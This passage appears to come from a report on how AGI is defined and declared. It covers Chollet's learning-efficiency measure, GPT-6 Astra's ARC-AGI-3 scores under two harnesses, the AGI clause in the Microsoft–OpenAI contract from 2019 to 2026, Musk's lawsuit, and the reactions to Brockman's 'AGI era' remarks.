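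For a single task, the definition is roughly

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the scope, with more weight on the more valuable ones. If two systems reach the same skill at an equally difficult task, and one needed half as much information in total, it scores twice as high. Chollet measures the information by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. Nobody can calculate those lengths exactly in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for marking them.

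*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. An experienced surgeon who now learns slowly can still do things that a quick student can't. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one, and he agrees that skill is the right measure when people only want the task done. For practical generality, the surgeon's skills count however long they took to learn. Learning efficiency matters because testers can't list every task in advance, and a system's record on unfamiliar tasks is the best guide to how it will do on the unlisted ones.

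### From puzzles to games

Chollet published the first ARC test with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that people probably have from birth or soon after, such as what an object is, how to count a few things and what "inside" means. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, so people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30.

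Both tests were vulnerable to the problem Chollet had warned about, in which developers raise a model's skill by training it on more data. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. The foundation suspects that this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the puzzles' standard number for each colour, although the prompt didn't give those numbers or name the test.

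ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the goal or what the keys do. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to reply. In the earlier puzzles all the evidence was on the page, whereas here the player has to decide what to try. (Chollet had suggested something like this in 2019: an interactive test that counts how much feedback a test-taker needs.)

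The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI takes and $h$ is the human baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI finished.

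ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%", meaning that at least two people finished every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that members of the public finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games. The baseline for each level is the median among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck and is harder to match than the ordinary tester's performance.

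### One level

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, describes, for example, the opening level of a public game called ls20. The screen contains a small blue and orange square, a white and grey plus sign, three red squares, a yellow bar, and a black box with a blue shape inside. A status box shows a larger copy of the shape, facing a different way.

A sensible player starts by pressing an arrow key. The blue and orange square moves one tile and the yellow bar gets shorter, so the square is probably the player's piece and the bar probably shows how many moves are left. The plus sign looks different from everything else, so the player walks onto it, and the shape in the status box changes. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) explain in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that this shape works as a key and the box as an exit. Once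 the two shapes match, the player walks into the box and the level ends.

The human baseline is about 10 actions. A player who tries the box too early and needs 14 actions scores (10/14)², or 51%. In the preview version that Rudakov and colleagues used, the second level added objects that refill the move counter, the third gave the key a colour as well as a shape, and the last hid part of the board.

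Two models from early 2026 scored below 1% on the private games, GPT-5.5 with 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for Breakout, the bat-and-ball arcade game, and scored 0% on it. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions even though it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. It did not recover from this mistake on the second level, which required it to push shapes into place.

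### Astra's scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the "semi-private" games, a set of 55 that the foundation keeps for testing companies' models. The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
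| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score in March was 0.5%. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.6% and took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, with 51.7% fewer per level on average. This run did not produce either of the two headline scores. ARC Prize says this efficiency surprised it. Before the launch, it had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved.

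ARC Prize noticed that Astra recorded each game in a compact shorthand of its own, with coordinates, rules and planned moves. One note, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had often identified what a key did without turning that into a usable rule.

By September 2026, Astra had learned these games from less experience than people need, measured in moves, but at a higher cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

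### What the second harness changed

OpenAI had found the cause of the low scores before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they answer, and that the original harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

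OpenAI changed two settings. The model kept its private reasoning from one action to the next, and compaction replaced a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

The Provider Adapter makes the same two changes for Astra. It gives Astra no hints about the games and no tools for writing code. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) with the adapter.

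The table supports OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort, but with the adapter, even the run without extra reasoning scored 96.7%. If Astra had been unable to understand the games, keeping its reasoning would only have preserved its mistakes, so the main obstacle seems to have been that it kept losing what it had worked out.

### The model or the system

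The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. ARC Prize had given the best argument for this position in its technical report, which explained that a harness can contain a great deal of human intelligence, when the foundation wanted to measure the machine's. The foundation found that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another game. It also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It concluded that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help designed for the task, and at first kept harnesses off its official leaderboard.

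The case for judging the whole system is that a model can't be tested on its own. Even the standard harness has to show Astra the game, pass on its moves and carry its notes forward. How the game is shown matters too. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of ls20 as a grid of numbers, and it used more than 200 actions without finishing. Given a picture of the same screen, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. This was a single trial, but people see a picture, so a model's score from the numbers alone may partly measure how well it reads the grid.

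People also rely on notes and instruments, and Chollet accepts that such outside resources make people more general, though he thinks only incrementally. The human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so their conditions were closer to the Provider Adapter than to the standard harness. In another ARC Prize run, by contrast, Astra could write and run code, and it built a program called maze_solver.py. ARC Prize attributes that result to the model and its tools together.

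The most useful distinction is between aids made for the test, which make a score unfair, and aids that a system has for everything it does. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so the 99.9% is a fair score for the kind of system that people use. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

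Other harness results warrant more caution. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Outside teams usually test on the public games. These are easier, and harness designers can study them beforehand.

### Whether a perfect score would be enough

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but did not call Astra AGI. It wrote that it had "made it clear" at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not be proof of AGI. Neither the launch announcement nor the April version of the technical report contains such a statement. The report does describe the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that will need new tests.

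The foundation had nevertheless taken this position long before Astra. In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the first ARC test, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said, "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI". It said AGI would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

Some of ARC Prize's other statements could be read differently. On a page from the preview period, *ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote that "We can declare the arrival of AGI" once a system matches human learning efficiency, and described the games as a way to measure that. In April 2026 the foundation wrote of its human test results, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, an interview with ARC Prize staff, presents the games in the same way. A reader could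 reasonably have expected an AI that beat the games to count as AGI.

These statements are consistent if passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. Drivers need to pass an eyesight test, for example, but passing it doesn't show that they can drive. A system that can't learn simple games as efficiently as people doesn't match human learning in general, but doing so would show only that it matches people on one sample of what they learn. The accusation that ARC Prize moved the goalposts is therefore wrong on the main point, though ARC Prize advertised the failures more boldly than it had explained what a success would mean.

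A different weakness of ARC Prize's 2024 criterion is that it gives no date for AGI's arrival. Designers who can't think of a task that defeats AI today may think of one next month, and ARC Prize doesn't say how long they would have to keep failing.

There is also direct evidence that a good score doesn't require a general system. ARC Prize runs a competition for programs that work offline, and in an early round the leading entry scored 1.21%, according to Banwait. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. That is higher than Astra's score with the standard harness, but competitors build their entries for these games, and nobody would expect the winner to do an accountant's job. Astra's result means more because the same system also writes software and proves theorems. (Faisal adds that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100% with the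 Provider Adapter.)

### What the games leave out

The score covers only part of Chollet's definition, because counting actions measures experience within a game but not the priors that a model brings from training. ARC Prize tries to control for those priors by making each game new and keeping most of them private. That works against a model that has memorised particular games, but less well against one trained on thousands of similar games. The concern is realistic, because OpenAI told ARC Prize in 2024 that it had trained o3 on 75% of the first test's public training puzzles.

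ARC Prize points out that the games are closed and predictable. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a fixed way to win. Like GDPval's tasks, they are much tidier than a real job. The games also exclude language by design. That makes it easier to compare systems with people, but it also means the games can't show whether a system could learn a trade from a manual or a conversation with an expert.

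They also do not test learning that lasts. A player has to carry lessons from one level to the next, which ARC Prize calls continual learning, but the test ends with the game. In his formula, Chollet similarly assumes that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, though he notes that one could extend the formula to learning over a lifetime. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's reasoning during a game but does not change the model, so the 99.9% score is not evidence of the lasting memory for which GPT-5 scored zero on the Hendrycks scale.

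## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract that depended on AGI, 2019–2026

Until April 2026, a declaration of AGI would have changed Microsoft's legal rights, whereas GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed no one's. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and the contract left OpenAI to declare when it had. More money depended on this than on any other case of the declaration standard, although OpenAI never made the declaration. The two companies changed the terms several times.

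| Terms | Who declared AGI | Criterion | Who checked | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No independent body | Microsoft's licence would not cover the AGI system |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Systems able to make about $100 billion in profits | No independent body | The same |
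| October 2025 | OpenAI | Not published | An independent expert panel | Microsoft would lose exclusivity, research methods and a share of revenue |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nobody | Nothing |

### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) said in its announcement that it needed money for computing power. The obvious way to get it was to build a product, but OpenAI said that would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

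The limit protected OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone, which would be hard to achieve if one company held the commercial rights to AGI. On a web page that VentureBeat quotes, OpenAI said its nonprofit board, which then had six members, would determine when it had "attained AGI". The licence would not cover a system that the board had determined to be AGI.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the clause as cancelling Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's own wording was narrower and excluded only the AGI system from Microsoft's rights. If the board had declared a new model to be AGI in 2022, Microsoft could presumably have kept using GPT-3, which it had licensed in 2020, but would have had no right to the new model.

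OpenAI described AGI in two different ways in 2019. Its July announcement described a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in a 2026 trial. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement used almost the same definition as OpenAI's Charter, but with "a highly autonomous system" in place of "systems". The singular stops many narrow programs from qualifying together. The board would still have had to decide what counted as "most" work, and no independent body would have reviewed its decision.

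### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported on an unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies. According to a TechCrunch summary that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

The figure came from how OpenAI had raised money. In 2019 it had set up what AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* calls a "capped-profit" structure, in which investors could earn a return only up to a limit. The test was therefore, in effect, whether OpenAI could pay its early investors the most it might owe them. It made sense for Microsoft to want this term, because it stopped OpenAI from ending the licence before OpenAI could afford to pay Microsoft's full return. In a 2023 piece that Willison also quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board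 handing the investors a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye".

Profit is a poor test of AGI, though, because it can change while the system's abilities stay the same. As the title of Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* suggests, it measures a business. Suppose a system brings in $20 billion a year and costs $10 billion a year to run, so that it makes $100 billion in profit over ten years. If a rival releases an equally good system and OpenAI has to cut its prices by a quarter while selling the same amount, the annual profit falls to $5 billion and the same total takes 20 years. If OpenAI has to halve its prices, it never makes a profit.

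The reported wording was also about what systems *could* earn, so the companies could not have settled the matter by looking at OpenAI's accounts. Someone would have had to forecast the earnings, and an optimistic forecaster could have announced AGI years before a cautious one. The wording didn't mention a time limit either, and a fairly ordinary product can earn $100 billion over enough decades.

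### The expert panel

OpenAI reorganised itself as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, which left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the accompanying changes to the contract. Any declaration of AGI would still come from OpenAI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify it.

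Siegler thought this was better than leaving the decision to OpenAI's board, which he called "a huge conflict of interest", but he doubted that a panel could define AGI when the companies themselves could not. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not say who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, also made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier.

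The panel's role was to verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. It could have rejected a premature declaration, but it had no role if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

The new terms also made AGI matter less. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now lasted through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The 2019 clause was meant to keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence. That protection ended in October 2025, although the clause remained for another six months.

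### A declaration in early 2026

If OpenAI had declared AGI on 2 February 2026 and the panel had verified it on 31 March, OpenAI's published terms would have changed Microsoft's position as follows.

| What Microsoft had | After the panel's decision |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Lost |
| Azure, its cloud service, as the only cloud through which developers could build on OpenAI's models | Lost |
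| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, through 2030 at the latest | Lost, four years and nine months early |
| A licence for models and products through 2032 | Kept, and extended to the AGI system |
| Rights to the models' weights (their learned settings), architecture and running code | Kept |
| A stake of about 27% in OpenAI | Kept |
| OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Kept |
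| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Stopped |

So Microsoft could have sold the AGI system for almost seven more years. But other companies could have sold it too, and Microsoft would have had to work out on its own how to build the next one.

The revenue share is the part most likely to have caused a fight. If it was worth $4 billion a year, to take an invented figure, the panel's decision would have moved $4 billion a year from Microsoft to OpenAI. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, so about $1.1 billion of that would have come back to it indirectly, for a net loss of about $2.9 billion. (The companies had also agreed to spread the payments over a longer period, so some money that OpenAI already owed might have arrived after March.)

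The published terms do not tie every change to the same event. The revenue share lasted until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which could mean until AGI was declared, until it was verified or until the system became good enough. The terms also limited the computing power Microsoft could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology, but only before AGI was "declared". On a literal reading, that limit would have ended on 2 February, eight weeks before the panel's decision. If the panel had then rejected the declaration, Microsoft would have kept its revenue share and its research rights, but it is less clear whether the limit would have returned. The full contract may well settle this, since press releases rarely include every definition.

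### Fixed dates instead of AGI

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. The same day, the *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The companies did not say what the definition was. It could have been the 2019 wording, the profit test, a combination of the two or something they had agreed in October.

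Two months later the companies dropped the AGI condition. OpenAI (2026), in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop sharing its revenue with OpenAI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI condition had gone, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

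OpenAI immediately got much of what a verified declaration would have given it, including the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. In return, Microsoft got four and a half years of payments that no declaration could stop. Exclusivity was probably worth less by then. Foley notes that OpenAI had already agreed to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, through Amazon's cloud, and that Microsoft had complained about the deal without going to court.

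### Reporting a fact and creating a status

A witness who says that the defendant stole a car is reporting a fact, and the report is false if somebody else took the car. A jury that returns a guilty verdict also changes the defendant's legal status. Even if the jury is mistaken, the defendant remains a convicted thief unless a higher court overturns the conviction. The philosopher J. L. Austin called statements that do something in this way "performatives". Marriage registrars and cricket umpires make them too.

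Under the October 2025 terms, if OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had agreed, AGI would have been reached for the purposes of the contract, and the revenue share would have stopped whether or not the panel was right. But the panel's decision would not have changed the model's abilities. If the model could not remember a conversation from Monday to Friday before the decision, it still could not have done so afterwards.

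The legal status of AGI could therefore have differed from the facts, and a lawyer and a computer scientist could have given opposite but correct answers to the question "Do we have AGI?" The panel might have approved a system that most researchers would not call general. Or OpenAI might have built a system that met every definition in use and not announced it, in which case Microsoft would have continued to collect its money.

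A company that had not signed the contract would have had no reason to accept the board's definition of AGI, so VentureBeat overstated the contract's power when it worried that OpenAI's six board members would be deciding for OpenAI "and therefore, the world". The real danger was that people would mistake the declaration for a finding about the technology. An investor who read that a panel of experts had verified AGI would probably make that mistake, and might not ask how the contract defined the term.

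That assumption would have some basis, because a panel that "verifies" something is supposed to look at evidence. The verdict's value to outsiders depends on whether they can see the criteria and the reasons. OpenAI and Microsoft kept their definition of AGI private, unlike a court, which usually publishes the law it applies.

### Reasons to declare early, or never

Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft, which gave it a reason to do so too early, the usual worry about letting a developer decide. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, thought it would declare AGI too late. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, argued that OpenAI's board would have "every reason to delay" and would keep putting off the declaration, because Microsoft wanted to keep its licence.

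Musk's reasoning started from November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had chosen their replacements and that the new directors knew too little about AI to judge independently. He also pointed out that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion at the time and that OpenAI could not operate without Microsoft's cloud. Musk owned a rival AI company and made these claims in a lawsuit, so they need some caution. His point about dependence is still good, because a company is unlikely to cut off a partner that funds it.

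OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI therefore depended on how much it needed Microsoft. In 2023 it needed Microsoft badly and had good reason to wait. By early 2026 it had money from Amazon and several cloud providers, and Microsoft's share of its revenue had become mostly a cost. OpenAI could have called the same model "not yet AGI" in 2023 and AGI in 2026 because its finances had improved.

OpenAI could also have benefited from its power to declare AGI without ever using it. If Microsoft thought there was a 10% chance of a declaration that would cost it $20 billion, it should have been willing to give up as much as $2 billion to remove the risk. The vaguer the criteria, the harder it would have been for Microsoft to rule a declaration out. There is no public evidence that OpenAI threatened to declare AGI, but negotiators on both sides would have known that it could make that threat.

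An independent panel addressed only half of this problem. It made an early declaration less likely to succeed, and so less useful as a threat, but it did nothing about a late one, because the panel had no role until OpenAI declared AGI. A better design would have let either company or the panel start the process. In practice, the panel would have needed that power because Microsoft would hardly ever have wanted to use it.

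### Why a contract might still use a panel

The argument for the October 2025 terms is that the expert panel would have given OpenAI and Microsoft a date, as an architect's certificate does in a building contract. Without the panel, the two companies would have ended up in court, where a judge who knew less about AI than the experts would have had to pick the date. Contracts often refer such questions to a neutral expert, for example when a buyer and a seller disagree about what a business is worth.

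The secrecy is also easier to defend in a contract than in science. Microsoft and OpenAI had to know what they had agreed, but they did not have to give the public a definition, just as two companies do not have to explain publicly how they price a lease. On this view, the mistake was to treat a private clause as a public standard for AGI.

This defence is right about what contracts need, but it works less well for these terms because the companies never showed that the panel could do the job. "Independent" might mean that neither company could appoint or pay its members, or only that the members worked somewhere else. An expert who values a business has accepted methods to apply, whereas the experts on an AGI panel might have split between those who think a system needs lasting memory and those who think it only has to do the work. The result would then have depended on who was on the panel.

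In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI instead wrote a fixed date into the contract, which removed the need for a panel to decide when the terms change. OpenAI gave "greater predictability" as one of the benefits. But a fixed date cannot serve the clause's original purpose. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that outperforms people at every job, Microsoft will have a licence to sell it, which it would not have had under the 2019 terms.

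### Musk's attempt to have a court decide

Musk tried to establish AGI through a court ruling, without a declaration. In a lawsuit filed in a San Francisco court in February 2024, he asked, among other things, for a ruling that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, "constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. A judge would then have made the decision that the contract gave to OpenAI's board.

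Musk cited GPT-4's exam results as evidence of its practical generality. It had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers, in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and 77% on an advanced exam for sommeliers. He also quoted a paper by Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The paper was a useful source for him because Microsoft stood to lose most if a court agreed that GPT-4 was AGI.

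None of this showed that GPT-4 met the contract's definition, which Musk's complaint did not quote. Musk claimed that GPT-4 was better than people at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", whereas the contract required "most" economically valuable work and a high degree of autonomy. A bar exam takes two days and tests a small part of what lawyers do. The phrase "yet still incomplete" also supports OpenAI's position at least as much as Musk's. Later assessments also count against the claim. GPT-4 scored 27% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, and Google DeepMind's researchers put the leading models of 2023 at the lowest of their five levels.

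Musk wanted a similar ruling on Q*, a project he knew about from a Reuters report, but he conceded in the same complaint that it was "not clear what Q* is". A court can order a company to hand over documents about a secret system, but it would have struggled to rule on how general Q* was when the plaintiff could not describe it.

The courts never answered the question. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024 but could still refile it, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported, and he brought a new one in federal court that August. The last claim in Musk (2024) is a request for declaratory relief, meaning a judge's statement of the parties' rights. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* reproduces the relevant passage, in which Musk added GPT-4o and other models to the list of supposed AGIs and noted that OpenAI denied they were AGI.

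Courthouse News reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed many of Musk's claims but let the fraud claims go ahead, and Musk dropped those just before the trial in April 2026. Good Morning America (2026) lists the two remaining claims against OpenAI as unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Both were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, and the jury could have decided them without knowing whether any model was AGI.

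According to The Information, Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. AGI came up constantly because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but the lawyers hardly discussed it directly.

On 18 May the jury took about two hours to reject Musk's claims. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury found he had missed a three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on the merits. The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing. The jury was advisory, and the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain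 about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase about competition law.

By the time of the trial, a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have made little difference to Microsoft. The October 2025 terms had already given it rights to models built after AGI, and the companies announced the end of the AGI condition on 27 April 2026, the day the trial began.

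## OpenAI's "AGI era" and the reactions to it, September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI held a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Reporters asked the company's president, Greg Brockman, whether OpenAI was declaring AGI, four months after it and Microsoft had taken AGI out of their contract. Brockman replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that he gave his own opinion rather than declaring AGI on OpenAI's behalf: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

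On a strict reading of the declaration standard, Brockman's remarks did not bring about AGI, because he declined to speak for the company. On a looser reading, AGI arrived on 3 September, because OpenAI's president said so at an OpenAI event. A declaration can set a date only if people agree on what counts as a declaration. Under the October 2025 contract, lawyers could have spent months on Brockman's sentence, but the AGI condition no longer applied, so he could speak more loosely.

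### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

Most of Brockman's other remarks were more tentative. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him predicting that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in pieces. He called it "reasonable" to see Astra as the first AGI model.

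He was less definite still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the announcement. There he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". (AGI Society gives this interview as the source of "we're there", but Brockman said that at the briefing.)

He came closest to giving a reason when he discussed computer use. Astra can use a screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does, so it can operate software that nobody has connected to an AI model. Brockman told Stratechery that people at OpenAI had this idea in 2015, because such a system could attempt any sort of task that people want help with. This argument relies on practical generality, meaning the range of things Astra can do.

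OpenAI was more restrained in writing. The main text of its launch post uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes the phased release as "helping ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is OpenAI's usual statement of its mission, though a reader could take it to mean that Astra is AGI.

Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the podcast *Sources* that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. He and Brockman partly agreed. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, and Siegler notes that both men expected people to recognise AGI's arrival in hindsight. But Altman's description makes it harder to treat Brockman's welcome as a technical finding.

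Within days of the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had already declared its arrival once that year, that time pointing to the popularity of AI agents. If AGI had arrived by the time of his earlier statement, Astra can't have brought it. Huang may have meant that the evidence was now stronger, but he didn't say what he was measuring.

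### One briefing and three definitions

Some reports followed Brockman's wording closely. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, separated Brockman's personal belief from the question of whether Astra qualified, which Brockman had left to users. But the headline attributed Brockman's closing words to OpenAI.

Other reports went further. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, cited the Washington Post as reporting that Brockman had told reporters the model "qualifies" as AGI. That fairly summarises what Brockman seems to believe but omits his hedge, since the same article quotes him leaving the judgement "up to the reader" before saying "I think we're there". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that "the company says" Astra probably marks the onset of AGI, which attributes one executive's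 opinion to OpenAI. Two weeks later, Musser also attributed the claim to OpenAI, but in the weaker form that AGI "may have arrived or become imminent".

The reports also differed on what Brockman was claiming. None of them quotes a definition from the briefing, so the reporters supplied their own from OpenAI's past statements:

- Franzen used the Charter definition.
- Constantin used OpenAI's other definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans".
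- Forlini wrote that OpenAI once defined AGI as able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, although the Charter requires only "most" of it.

The three articles about the briefing reported very different standards. A system that was better than people at 60% of paid work would meet the first, might meet the second and would clearly fail the third.

### What could show the claim wrong

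Brockman and Huang made several claims, and some are easier to check than others.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Unclear, because nobody has said what marks the era |
| People looking back in a couple of years will date AGI to about now | In 2028, most people give a much later date or say that AGI still hasn't arrived |
| The previous model, Astra or the next one will cross most people's threshold | After the next model, most people in a survey say that it isn't AGI |
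| "For me personally, I do think we're there" | As a report of his opinion, only evidence that he doesn't hold it |
| "AGI has arrived" | Nothing in particular until Huang gives a definition |

The claims about hindsight and about most people's threshold are the most testable, but they are predictions about opinion. They could come true because journalists kept using the catchy phrase "AGI era". Brockman could also be wrong, however capable machines became, if people refused to call any of them AGI.

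In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about education, defends the idea of an AGI era but calls Astra only "proto-AGI". Bauschard points out that the first smartphone began the smartphone era despite lacking many features of today's phones, and says that Brockman was making a historical claim, which is harder to falsify than a measurement. The comparison gives less support to the "proto-AGI" verdict, because the first smartphone was already a smartphone. By analogy, the first system of the AGI era should already be an AGI, even if a poor one.

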